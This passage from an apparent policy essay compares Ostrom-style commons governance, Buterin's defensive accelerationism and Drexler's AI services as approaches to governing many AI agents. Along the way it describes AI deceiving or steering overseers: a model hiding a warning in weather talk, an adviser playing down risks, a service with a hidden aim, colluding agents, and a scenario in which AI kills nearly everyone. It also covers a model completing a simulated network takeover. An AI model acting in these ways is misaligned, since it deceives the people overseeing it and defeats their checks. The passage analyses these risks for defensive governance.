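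Fines worked badly when players could not talk to each other. Players could pay a fee to fine someone else, which improved behaviour, but they did this so often that the fees and fines outweighed the gains and left the group much worse off. A few fines looked like revenge on people who had imposed earlier ones. The groups that did best talked first and chose to adopt their own penalty system. They earned 90 per cent of the maximum after deducting the fines. Some of that success may be due to the kind of group that chooses a penalty system, rather than to the system itself.

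*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* casts more doubt on fines. In that experiment, too, the return on each contribution varied with the total contributed. Letting players punish each other raised neither cooperation nor the yield, even when they could also talk, whereas talk alone was effective. Punishment has worked better in games like the four-player token game, where every contributed token returns the same amount, so punishment that works there may fail in a fishery.

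An experiment in Colombia compared letting villagers talk with imposing a rule from outside. The villagers, who depended on local forests, decided how much time to spend harvesting. In five villages they could talk between rounds, and in five others the experimenters announced a legal limit set at the best level for the group, with a one in sixteen chance of inspection in each round. Villagers given the limit harvested more than those who could talk. With so few inspections, a fine would have to be sixteen times the gain from cheating to deter a purely selfish person, so the result counts against weak central rules more than strong ones, although inspections that rare are realistic in much of the countryside.

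Nearly all of these successes depend on people meeting repeatedly and being able to find out something about what the others do. Laboratory groups that could see less of one another's actions found it harder to make good arrangements, even when they could talk. The number of people matters less than one might expect. Lam studied canal systems with up to 475 irrigators and found no link between the number of irrigators and how well a system performed. But 475 farmers in one valley are still a far smaller group than millions of agents on the internet.

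### Delay, duplication and hidden power

McGinnis calls coordination failure the Achilles' heel of polycentric governance, which is a problem for a proposal meant to solve coordination failure. Coordination between authorities is itself a public good. Each authority benefits if the others align their work with its own, but would rather they did the adjusting. Merging two departments is hard for much the same reason that it is hard to get people to contribute to a shared fund.

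Such systems are also slow to make large changes, because many bodies can block them. They can keep adapting in small ways for decades without making a large change they need. McGinnis uses American health care as his example. Public and private organizations built it piece by piece, each to serve some group, so it duplicates effort in some places and leaves gaps in others. People who already have decent coverage resist wider reform that might threaten it.

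When many bodies share responsibility, it is harder to see who holds power. A resident with a polluted well may not know whether to blame the county, the water district or the state, and each can blame the others. McGinnis adds that small groups with concentrated interests organize more easily than large, scattered ones, so they tend to gain more from a system that offers many places to apply pressure. They can also shift the burdens of their cooperation onto people who haven't organized. He hopes that a group that dominates one part of society will meet resistance from others, such as courts or churches, but the structure doesn't guarantee this.

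### Copied, renamed and very fast

Companies that deploy AI agents already face part of this problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. In the simplest case, one organization controls every agent. Under what the paper calls federated governance, several organizations put their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents run on public infrastructure with no central authority, and any governance emerges polycentrically.

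The federated case looks most like the canal, because a marketplace can list its members, record every offer and expel an agent that cheats. The open internet is closer to an unfenced pasture, where Hardin's pessimistic theory fits fairly well. Reid and colleagues consider two ways to deploy agents there, either restricting what an agent can do or letting general-purpose agents take part in polycentric governance. They also look for gaps that neither single organizations nor voluntary coalitions can close, where Ostrom would have called in a larger authority.

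Copying and renaming agents does the most damage to boundaries and graduated sanctions. Suppose an agent gains 6 tokens each time it cheats and is always caught. The fines are 1 token for a first offence, 4 for a second and 16 for a third. An agent that cheats three times under one name gains 18 tokens and pays 21. If its owner renames it after each offence, every offence is treated as its first, so it pays only 3 and comes out 15 ahead.

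The obvious fix is to attach the record to the person or company behind the agent, who is harder to replace. A marketplace could also require a deposit from every newcomer. In this example, losing a deposit of more than 5 tokens on top of the first fine would make cheating unprofitable. But an honest mistake would then cost a newcomer as much as fraud, which removes Ostrom's small first penalty. Poorer users may also be unable to pay the deposit.

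Voting has a similar weakness. If each agent in a shared system can vote on the system's rules, a company can win by starting more copies of its agent. The votes would have to belong to the people and organizations affected, including those who own no agents, and the system would need a way to count them.

Speed helps with monitoring in one respect, because software can easily log every transaction, whereas a farmer can't watch forty gates all night. But a log is useful only if somebody understands it. The AI that passed on a hidden warning by talking about the weather would have left a clear, harmless-looking record. Reid and colleagues include this kind of hidden coordination among the failures they examine, along with oversight that becomes overloaded before people can step in.

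A court that meets once a week can handle disputes over a night's water, but an AI agent that makes one trade per second completes 604,800 trades between sittings. Other software would have to settle most of the agents' disputes, and humans would hear appeals. The agents' users would need to be able to replace the software that acts as judge, because otherwise the company that supplies it could become the central authority that polycentric governance is meant to avoid.

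Learning from mistakes may be the hardest part of Ostrom's approach to apply to AI. Ostrom expects users to organize only after they have seen real scarcity, and warns that a sudden shock can come too fast for them to adapt. Farmers who share a canal can survive a bad season while they work out better rules. Graduated sanctions also depend on the community surviving the first offence. That works when a shopping agent breaks a promise. But a community may not survive an AI system helping somebody make a biological weapon, so harms of that size need strict limits before anyone offends.

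The people harmed may also be outside the group that makes the rules. Farmers who wreck their canal lose their own crops, so they have a strong reason to look after it. AI companies, however, can agree on rules that suit all of them while the harm falls on people outside the agreement. Ostrom says that when one group's activities affect others, outside authorities can help the groups settle the conflict or take a more active part in governing the resource.

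So the two principles that involve higher authorities, recognition and nesting, matter even more for AI than they did on the canal. Recognition could be as simple as a court agreeing to enforce a marketplace's rules. It may also require a change in the law, since an agreement between rival companies to hold back a dangerous product can look like a cartel. Nesting is harder, because agents cross borders easily and the strongest enforcers are national. If an owner lives in a country that won't collect the marketplace's fines, the marketplace can only expel the agent, which does little good if the owner can bring it back under another name. Any further layer would have to start with identity checks that work across countries and marketplaces. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing pieces, and a group of marketplaces could start work on them without waiting for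 a treaty.

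## Defensive accelerationism: making defence cheaper than attack

Ostrom's institutions mostly deal with people after they have broken a rule, whereas Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism is about building defences before an attack. If buildings filter viruses out of the air and software has few flaws to exploit, most attacks do little damage, whether or not anyone can find and punish the attacker.

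Buterin (2023) set out defensive accelerationism in *My techno-optimism*, as part of a debate about whether to speed up or slow down technology. He thinks technology has done people enormous good, but he doesn't expect the pursuit of profit to lead reliably in safe directions. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. He therefore wants people to choose which technologies to develop and to put defensive ones first, especially those that work without a central authority.

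Buterin's position has changed little since then. In February 2026 HODL FM quoted him arguing against "undifferentiated acceleration" towards artificial general intelligence. That May, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom.

### Why strong defence supports decentralization

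Buterin's favourite example is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power, referendums settle major questions and many people couldn't name the president. He gives part of the credit to good political strategy and part to the mountains, which make the country hard to invade. The hill peoples of Zomia, in highland Southeast Asia, stayed free of nearby states for similar reasons. He sees the opposite of good government on the open Eurasian steppe, where armies could ride in from any side. He thinks the best setting is one where voluntary trade is easy and invasion is hard. The weaker side needs these same conditions to be able to bargain at all.

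Where attack is easy, people look for a protector. *d/acc* predicts that a period of war of all against all will be followed by rule by the strongest. Buterin therefore criticizes people who want to spread powerful AI as widely as possible without considering defence. He argues that they may prevent one group from seizing power today, but sooner or later there will be a disaster, or somebody will offer protection from one and never step down.

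He is just as wary of centrally run defence, because a central authority can be the source of the danger. During the Covid pandemic, he writes, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. AI could also make a bad central government harder to escape. Emperors had to rely on distant officials who could ignore them, but a few hundred people with AI surveillance might be able to watch a whole country.

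An experiment that went wrong gives a further reason. Gitcoin Grants distributes money among public projects using a formula that favours those with many supporters. In one round, some of the biggest winners were Twitter influencers whom other participants considered harmful. Buterin proposed letting people also pay a dollar to reduce a project's funding, and many participants hated it. He concluded that decentralized groups are much worse at dealing with harm than at rewarding good work. Ostrom's laboratory groups had a similar problem when they could fine each other but not talk.

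Defensive technology lets a community avoid some of these judgments. People have less reason to argue over what to censor when every browser has a good scam detector, and less reason to go after those who spread a disease when vaccines arrive faster.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology into physical, biological, cyber and information defence. Cyber defence covers attacks where reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is, such as a theft from someone's account, while information defence covers cases where they may not agree, such as a misleading political claim.

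For physical defence, he values resilient infrastructure above anti-missile systems. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, not from the blast and initial radiation. Solar panels, batteries and a satellite internet link can keep a town's lights and communications on after an attack on the national grid, and they are of little use for attacking anyone.

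Clean air combined with fast testing is the biological mechanism with the clearest numbers. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) guesses that filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps could reduce transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, tests that immediately tell people they are infected by a further factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a further factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission by a factor of 18, near the top of his overall range of 10 to 20.

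A disease dies out when each infected person passes it to fewer than one other on average. Buterin says a reduction of this size would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Epidemiologists usually estimate that a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity. Dividing those figures by 18 gives between 0.7 and 1, which is just enough, but dividing them by 10 gives between 1.2 and 1.8, and measles keeps spreading. Most diseases are far less contagious, so the plan has more room for error with them. Its great advantage is that filters work even on viruses nobody has identified yet.

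In cyber defence, one of his main examples is the zero-knowledge proof, a way of proving a fact without revealing the information behind it. A woman with a digital passport could prove that she is a citizen of her country, and that she hasn't already registered, without revealing her name. A marketplace for AI agents could allow one account per person and attach penalties to it, which would make it much harder for an owner to bring back a banned agent under a new name. The method depends on governments to issue passports honestly, and companies would need some equivalent of a passport.

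Buterin's example for information defence is Community Notes on Twitter, now X, where users write corrections to other people's posts. The system favours notes that people from across the political spectrum approve, so a faction can't get its way just by having more members. More recently, he has called for AI that runs on a person's own device, serves that person's interests, and warns of scams and manipulation. Someone targeted by a highly persuasive AI would then have an assistant that is nearly as capable.

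Sorting technologies into defensive and offensive is harder than the examples suggest. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) points out that many nuclear-armed states describe their weapons as defensive, and that a group could let people die by withholding a vaccine, though nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. An AI that finds flaws in software is even harder to classify. A developer can use it to repair her program and a thief can use it to break in, so its effect depends on who uses it first and how quickly the repairs reach users.

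### If everyone's AI improves

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario about the next few years of AI. In its darker ending, a superintelligent AI quietly spreads biological weapons in major cities in 2030 and kills nearly everyone. Buterin replies that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though it also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit filters and sensors in our buildings.

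The defence doesn't have to be perfect, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, and a good chance that its attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it. For this to work, Buterin argues, local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks all three conditions depend partly on choices that people make in the next few years.

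Defensive accelerationism requires somebody to stay close behind the leader. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one party gets far ahead. He told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, their relative power stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. Suppose a system twice as capable also grows at twice the percentage rate. A leader that starts 10 per cent ahead will be 22 per cent ahead when its rival has doubled in capability, and eleven times as capable as its rival when the rival has grown tenfold.

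Buterin also doubts that rivals will stay evenly matched by themselves. Ethereum's developers want no single program to run more than half of the network, and the share of the leading one, Prysm, fell from above 70 per cent to under 45. Buterin credits a deliberate campaign and doesn't think the market would have done it. He fears that nothing could restore the balance among superintelligent AIs acting independently once it was lost. Nielsen agrees, since information businesses often end up with one company holding most of the market. Buterin hopes people will eventually merge with AI, beginning with tools that keep a human involved at each step and moving on to brain-computer interfaces.

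### Liability and the soft pause

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that his defences would be fine if we had fifty years, but that superintelligence might be about six years away, so somebody would have to slow down the dangerous work as well as speed up the useful work. *d/acc* proposes two measures in response. The first is legal liability, which lets people sue for the harm an AI causes.

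He would first hold users responsible, since they decide what the AI does. Users who may have to pay for damage will prefer tools that follow instructions closely over agents that act on their own, and developers will compete to sell such tools. But some users are anonymous or have no money, so he would extend responsibility to the companies that offer AI as a service and those that build it. Companies that keep more control over a system should bear more responsibility.

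His most unusual suggestion is to extend liability to anyone whose equipment an AI takes over to do catastrophic harm. Suppose an AI breaks into a logistics firm's servers and uses them to shut down a port. The firm would owe damages even though it was a victim of the break-in. Insurers would therefore want to know beforehand how well this firm and thousands like it protect their servers. The rule would lead firms to spend money on defence without an official deciding which defences to buy.

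Buterin prefers liability to rules about particular models, which he thinks go out of date. The Californian bill SB-1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards DeepSeek reported training a strong model for about $6 million. But liability has limits too. A firm worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay only 1% of it, and nobody could sue if everyone were dead. Liability also doesn't constrain armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and which safety laws normally exempt.

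If he were convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to impose a soft pause, cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years. Manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer laptops. To keep running, the hardware would need weekly signatures from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.

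The same signatures would work for every device, so the three bodies couldn't shut down one country's machines and leave another's running. For the same reason, an army would find it hard to get an exemption, whereas under an ordinary legal ban it could ask for one. Inspectors could check the hardware at random. In normal weeks developers would hardly notice the scheme.

This is a form of central control, because any one of three offices could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. The offices could take only this one crude action, which affects everyone equally, so their power would be harder to abuse than that of a licensing office that can favour its friends. But a hospital's AI would stop along with a weapons laboratory's, and the three offices would be under immense pressure to keep signing.

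It would take time to set up, because machines already in use lack the chip and would have to go out of service first. Buterin calls both measures temporary because computers improve, and whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. A pause is meant to give people time to build the filters, the tests and the secure software. In July 2025 he still favoured slowing down superintelligent AI, and thought a treaty on the most advanced hardware was probably the least intrusive way to do it.

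### Who pays for defence

A café owner can install an air filter for $1,000 a year. It prevents $300 worth of illness for her and her staff, and $2,000 worth for customers and their families. Society gains from the filter, but she loses $700 by buying it. As in the token game, most of the return goes to other people. A lock on the café's door mostly benefits the owner, so owners buy locks without outside help.

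Nielsen thinks that much of safety and security is like the filter, and that Buterin's essay never explains how to change the market so that people supply enough safety and security. He notes that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Appealing to engineers to build good things won't close a gap that large. Nielsen (2024) returns to the problem of supplying enough safety as technology grows more powerful in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*

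*d/acc* concedes that minimizing central points of control removes many of the usual ways to make money, because a company that gives away its designs can't easily charge for them. Buterin proposes improving how communities fund public goods. He has worked for years on quadratic funding, in which a pool of money tops up people's donations. To find a project's total, the organizers add up the square roots of the individual donations and square the result. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project gets 100² = $10,000, whereas a single donation of $100 gets no top-up.

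The formula rewards broad support, but a donor who splits her $100 among a hundred false names also gets $10,000 for her project. Preventing this requires the same identity checks as a market for AI agents. Buterin also reports that project leaders spend their time campaigning and that little-known software everybody depends on gets nothing.

In Buterin's newer scheme, deep funding, a jury answers small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Anyone can submit an AI model to answer all the remaining questions, and the organizers use the weighted mix of models that best matches the jury's answers. This may well divide money more sensibly, but it leaves open Nielsen's question of who will provide the money. Among Buterin's proposals, liability comes closest to answering that question, because it makes people pay for neglecting defence.

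### What happens when both sides spend more

The programme depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing it. If each dollar spent on attack takes a hundred dollars to stop, local groups can't protect themselves, however much technology they build. The balance also has to favour defence in every field that could bring catastrophe, since an attacker can choose where to strike.

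The balance between attack and defence in a field can shift even if nobody invents anything new. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) used simple models of ground invasions and attacks on software. They found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

This can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the developer and an attacker search for them separately, each with a chance *p* of finding any given flaw. The developer repairs every flaw she finds, so the attacker can use only those that he finds and she misses. On average, that leaves him with 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws.

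| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

As the share of flaws that each side finds rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the attacker is left with more flaws to exploit. Above 50 per cent he is left with fewer, because the developer finds most of what he finds. But he may need only one flaw, so the developer has to find nearly all of them before the program is safe. If only the attacker improves, the result is much worse for the developer. If the attacker finds 90 per cent of the flaws and the developer finds half, the attacker can still exploit 45 per cent of them.

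Buterin expects software to reach the bottom of this table. He argues that once good bug-finding AI is freely available, developers will run it before every release and find all the flaws first. He makes exceptions for programs that aren't critical to security, where companies will prefer to add features, and for flaws that arise because people can't state precisely what they want. His argument also depends on people installing the fixes, since a hospital that runs a ten-year-old system gains nothing from a flawless new version.

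### Evidence from software

DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, tested automated defence in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final in August 2025, the teams' systems looked for flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used open-source software. They found 54 of these flaws but repaired only 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average, which even a small project could afford. The finalists agreed to publish their systems, which a decentralized defence requires. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

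In April 2026 Mozilla said that version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. Mozilla concluded that the number of flaws is limited and that defenders can now hope to find them all. Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik*, cites this to support his view that AI bug-finding will cause serious trouble for a while and then leave defenders better off than before. Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, because it has a paid security team and updates itself on most computers.

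The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the same model's ability to attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated takeover of a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test doesn't show that the model could defeat a well-defended company. But many organizations aren't well defended, and they are the most exposed while attackers improve faster than they do.

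Together, the results suggest that better AI helps both sides, and that defenders gain more where they can search first and deliver repairs quickly. They don't show how far down the table today's software has moved, because that would require knowing how many flaws remain, including undiscovered ones that nobody can count.

In formal verification, a programmer writes down what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program does it. For example, one project has proved that anyone who could learn something about Signal's message keys just by listening in could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be very hard. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software, but Buterin expects AI to write many of them. *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026) describes this outlook as contrarian.

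Verified software can still fail. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* described five new vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, a company known for verification. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code, but that distinction makes little difference to people using the libraries. Buterin discusses an earlier flaw in one of these libraries, which made it produce different signatures on different machines from the same input. The flaw was in a part whose proof was unfinished. He traces most such failures to parts that developers left unproved or requirements that they forgot to write down.

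### Defenders chosen by the developers

Anthropic at first gave access to Mythos Preview only to a group of large technology companies and a few dozen other organizations that build or maintain important software. OpenAI also reserved its strongest cyber tools of 2026 for users it had vetted. These limits let software developers search for flaws before attackers have the tool, which may have spared many Firefox users a break-in.

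Giving selected defenders early access also centralizes the decision about whom to protect first. Two companies chose the defenders, and a regional bank or a volunteer who maintains a small program had to wait for other people's repairs. Buterin wants defence that doesn't require trust in whoever is in charge, and he considers the spread of technology necessary for a balance of power. A short head start is easier to reconcile with that aim than a permanent one. Until the head start ends, the chosen defenders also depend on the companies for continued access.

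### Evidence from biology

The best evidence on biological attack comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In the trial, 153 people with little experience attempted a series of tasks like those required for work on viruses. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5.2 per cent of the first group completed the core series of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

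The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Too few people finished the whole series for the trial to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now more than a year old. It also tested beginners, so it provides little evidence about what AI could do for a trained biologist.

The trial is mildly reassuring about attack, but it didn't test defence, which is harder to deploy against airborne disease than in software. A browser company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight. Reducing the spread of an airborne disease requires somebody to buy and maintain filters in schools, offices and buses, mostly for other people's benefit, and that can take years even when everyone agrees on it. Buterin's figures for clean air and testing are estimates of what such measures could achieve, and no city has yet installed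 the full set.

Software also has a limited number of flaws, but nobody knows whether there is a similar limit to what an attacker could try with biology. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that would be easy to make once someone understood them and that no defence could stop. He finds Buterin's approach very sensible if no such recipes exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that they may, and in that case Nielsen thinks defence is a good start, but that the only protection against such a recipe is for nobody to learn it.

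## AI built as many narrow services

Clean air and secure software protect people from AI that somebody else has built and released. Eric Drexler focuses on what kind of AI people build. He wrote his report on AI services at Oxford between 2016 and 2018, when most studies of very advanced AI were about a single agent pursuing its own goals. He thinks people can have all the useful capabilities of such an agent without building one.

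### From research to general capability

Every AI system comes from research and development, which consists of many separate technical jobs, such as inventing training methods, writing tests, designing chips and asking customers what they need. Drexler points out that none of these jobs requires general intelligence.

They are also human tasks, so anyone who expects AI to take over human tasks in general should expect it to take over these too. By 2018, AI systems were already designing neural networks, the layered programs behind most modern AI, better than human specialists could. A senior person at the AI laboratory DeepMind told Drexler that another laborious part of the work would still need human judgement. Drexler replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" DeepMind then published a paper in which software chose training settings better than people did.

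Each job that software takes over speeds up research, and faster research helps automate the remaining jobs. The mathematician I. J. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. In Drexler's version, separate tools do the designing, training and testing, and the whole stock of tools improves without any program rewriting itself.

General capability then belongs to the whole collection of services, which together can take on any task, and not to any single service. A translation program doesn't need to be able to build a chess program. If a customer wants something new, one service can identify the requirements, others can design, train and test it, and others can monitor how it performs in use. According to Drexler, the "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as the "general" in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

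The argument relies on a distinction between learning and skill. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories would still be an expert. Learning and skill usually go together in people, but a company can train a program, freeze it, and sell copies that never learn anything more, so each copy stays as it was when the testers approved it.

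Some of the products in this picture are agents. Drexler counts a self-driving car as one because it plans and acts towards a goal, and he expects people to want many more such agents. But the car's maker, not the car itself, develops each improved version, training it centrally on driving data from the whole fleet and then sending it out to the cars.

### What keeps a service within bounds

A service, in Drexler's sense, does something that someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". A translation service, for example, has a limited amount of computing power and finishes when it returns the text. Developers who want it to be fast and cheap will remove whatever doesn't help it translate. Better engineering therefore narrows what the program does, and Drexler writes that well-optimized components will have no spare computing time to use on thoughts of world domination.

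Engineers can also limit the information a program has, because it can't use or pass on a fact that it never received and can't work out. For example, it couldn't deduce an encyclopedia article from physics alone. If every job starts from the same frozen copy of the program, nothing carries over from the last job. Engineers can impose these limits without understanding the numbers inside the network. They can also monitor which other services a program calls. A program that organizes food production would be expected to call a delivery service, but a request for help making nerve poisons should set off an alarm.

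A service limited to one task can still have broad knowledge. Knowledge of chemistry helps a service translate chemistry books, and translating novels requires an understanding of why people quarrel. Drexler thinks a program could have knowledge of nearly everything in the world and still only translate text.

Bostrom argued that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves, become more capable and acquire resources. Drexler recalls an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to play the best possible chess converts everything it can reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replies that this reasoning holds only if the system's goal extends indefinitely into the future.

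Suppose a program could double its speed by spending 100 hours taking over other people's computers. This wouldn't help it translate a book in ten hours, because the deadline would pass first. But a program with the goal of translating as many books as possible in 10,000 hours would lose the first 100 hours and then do 19,800 hours' worth of work in the remaining 9,900. Only the second program would have a reason to take over the computers, even if both were equally intelligent.

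People choose which tasks to set, though, and they will sometimes want to set long ones instead of short ones. Drexler describes a program that learns by trial and reward, has full access to the internet, and is told to bring as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid to cause one.

Bounded tasks don't make the economy as a whole bounded. Firms compete for resources and better technology year after year, even though every job they order has an end date. Drexler calls these broad tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light, and warns against mistaking them for the will of a single agent. They could still lead to outcomes that people don't want.

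### A hospital, job by job

Other researchers had worried that an AI agent told to cure cancer might steal equipment or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answers that medical research is thousands of different jobs, and that developers would have little reason to hand it over as one. He divides engineering design in the same way. Suppose a town wants a hospital with 200 beds:

| Job | What the services do | What people decide |
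|---|---|---|
| Listen | Turn the wishes of doctors, patients and the council into requirements | Site, size and budget |
| Propose | Draw up several designs independently | Nothing yet |
| Criticize | Look for faults, such as blocked fire exits or wards that spread infection | Which faults rule a design out |
| Cost | Estimate the price, timetable and risks of each design | Which design to build |
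| Carry out | Order materials, schedule crews and steer machines | Contracts, large changes and whether to stop |
| Check | Compare the finished building with the plan | Repairs, and whom to hire next time |

People keep the decisions that can wait. Software must control a crane directly, because the crane has to stop within a second when the wind rises. But a council can take a month to choose a building, and Drexler argues that software able to make an excellent decision could instead offer several excellent options. He expects senior people to keep such decisions, since they have little to gain from giving them up.

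An adviser can still steer the people who choose. Suppose a plan would be worth 10 to the town, and the council is 50 per cent likely to adopt it. If developers train the adviser to get results, the plan scores 5 on average. The adviser could raise the chance of adoption to 90 per cent, and the score to 9, by playing down the risk of delays. Drexler would instead score the plan on how well it would work *if* the council adopted it. That score is 10 whatever the chance of adoption, so the adviser gains nothing by misleading anyone. He concedes that the market may undo this, because companies that sell advice earn more when customers like what they hear.

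Errors are the easier problem. If one costing service prices steel at half its real cost, a second service from another supplier will give a much higher total, prompting someone to check the difference. If both use the same faulty price list, the council may choose a building it can't afford. But the costing services can't alter the drawings, so their error doesn't change design features such as the fire exits.

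A hidden aim is harder to catch. Suppose one design service secretly favours a particular manufacturer's ventilation system. It can include that system in its plan and exaggerate the benefits. It can't sign the contract or delete rival designs, and because it keeps no memory between jobs, it can't learn which tricks worked on the last town. The critics may notice that another design moves as much air for less money, but they may also miss the flaw. If each of three critics independently misses it one time in five, it gets past all three less than once in a hundred times, but if they all miss it in the same cases, it gets through one time in five.

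The ordering service could do the most direct damage, because it spends money. Even with a limit of $50,000 per order, the town could lose $5 million in a five-day week at 20 orders a day. The town also needs a limit on total spending and a treasurer who reads the bank statements.

### Where the model is weakest

Drexler says there is no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents. A set of services that can build anything can build a self-improving agent with open-ended goals, and he expects somebody to do it unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that by then everyone else will also have powerful services for advice and security. Buterin similarly hopes that defenders won't fall far behind. Both men also worry about the people in charge. When asked whether large companies could be trusted to align their AI, Drexler said he worried more about whether the organizations themselves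 shared general human goals.

By 2023 he had to take account of language models, which he hadn't foreseen. He had pictured specialized programs for specialized work, but a single model could now translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought his picture fitted, because companies adapt a general model to a narrow role with further training and instructions, which makes it cheaper and more reliable. But he accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. His argument that packing so many skills into one system would be too complicated was now much weaker. He also noted that a model with no goals of its own can, if prompted, act the part of a system that has them, including one that plans to conquer the world.

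In our town, then, the designer, the critic and the cost estimator might be one model with three sets of instructions. Each would know everything the others know and would probably share many of their mistakes, so more of the safety has to come from limits the town can set on what each copy remembers, which tools it can use and how long it runs. In later work, Drexler uses the term "open agency" for a lasting division of labour among such systems, as opposed to a single unified agent.

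Language models also bear on the economist Robin Hanson's question about the report, which was how "lumpy" AI services will be, meaning whether ability will be spread over thousands of small services or concentrated in a few large ones. A town that distrusts one critic can hire another if there are thousands of suppliers, but it has far less choice than a long list of products suggests if three companies supply the models behind nearly every service. Commercial pressure to merge the services into one agent could reduce that choice further.

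### Services without goals of their own

Sutton expects AI systems to have their own goals, so he needs institutions that give them a reason to cooperate. Drexler's services don't need one, because a program that translates a page and stops has no use for a share of the gains and no alternative it would prefer to cooperating. The town needs its design and critic services to do different jobs well, but it doesn't have to offer them incentives to do so.

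Drexler has a different reason to prefer many systems to one. Separate systems can check each other's work, and none needs a goal broad enough to give it a motive for taking over. He also argues that the conditions for collusion among them are fragile and easy to disrupt. The remaining conflicts are mainly between the people who own and use the services. For example, a hospital and an insurer can still dispute bills when each one's software does exactly what its owner wants.

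In Drexler's model, one company or government could still own all the services. He says that automated research is compatible with both decentralized and strongly centralized development, and that accelerating progress could concentrate capabilities. Pooling data, as the car maker does, already favours whoever has the largest fleet. A world of narrow services may therefore leave most people with little power, even if none of the software seeks power.

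### General capability that nobody planned

Drexler mostly describes services that somebody deliberately fits together. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from his model but ask what happens when agents with different owners find each other. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general capability may first appear in a group of coordinating agents, none of which is general alone.

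They give the example of a financial report. One agent takes the order and asks a second to find market news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue figures, a fourth runs the calculations, and the first writes up the result. None of the agents could have produced the report alone. As agents with other skills join, the network can do more such jobs, and it might eventually do everything that people can routinely do.

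Cost favors narrow services because the most capable model is too expensive for most everyday jobs, and a cheaper specialist will often do. Agents also have different tools and access to different data. Tomašev and colleagues think that common communication standards may matter as much as better agents, because they let agents find each other and delegate work. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but if connecting them becomes nearly free, it could grow complicated faster than anyone can build safeguards.

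The change might also be sudden. Somebody could release a better program for splitting jobs among agents, and the agents already online would together become much more capable overnight. Developers can test a single model before they release it, but nobody releases a patchwork of agents as a whole, so there is no equivalent point at which to test it. Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects, and for clusters of agents that interact closely over long periods.

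People could be part of the patchwork too. Agents might set the objective, coordinate the work, and pay an engineer to inspect a pipe or a courier to move a box. This would reverse the roles in the hospital example, where people made the main choices and software did the narrow jobs.

### A market with gates, records and deposits

Since these agents can belong to anyone, Tomašev and colleagues would regulate the market where the agents trade as well as the agents themselves. Because they don't expect any single measure to be enough, they want several layers of protection that fail for different reasons, so that one layer catches what another misses.

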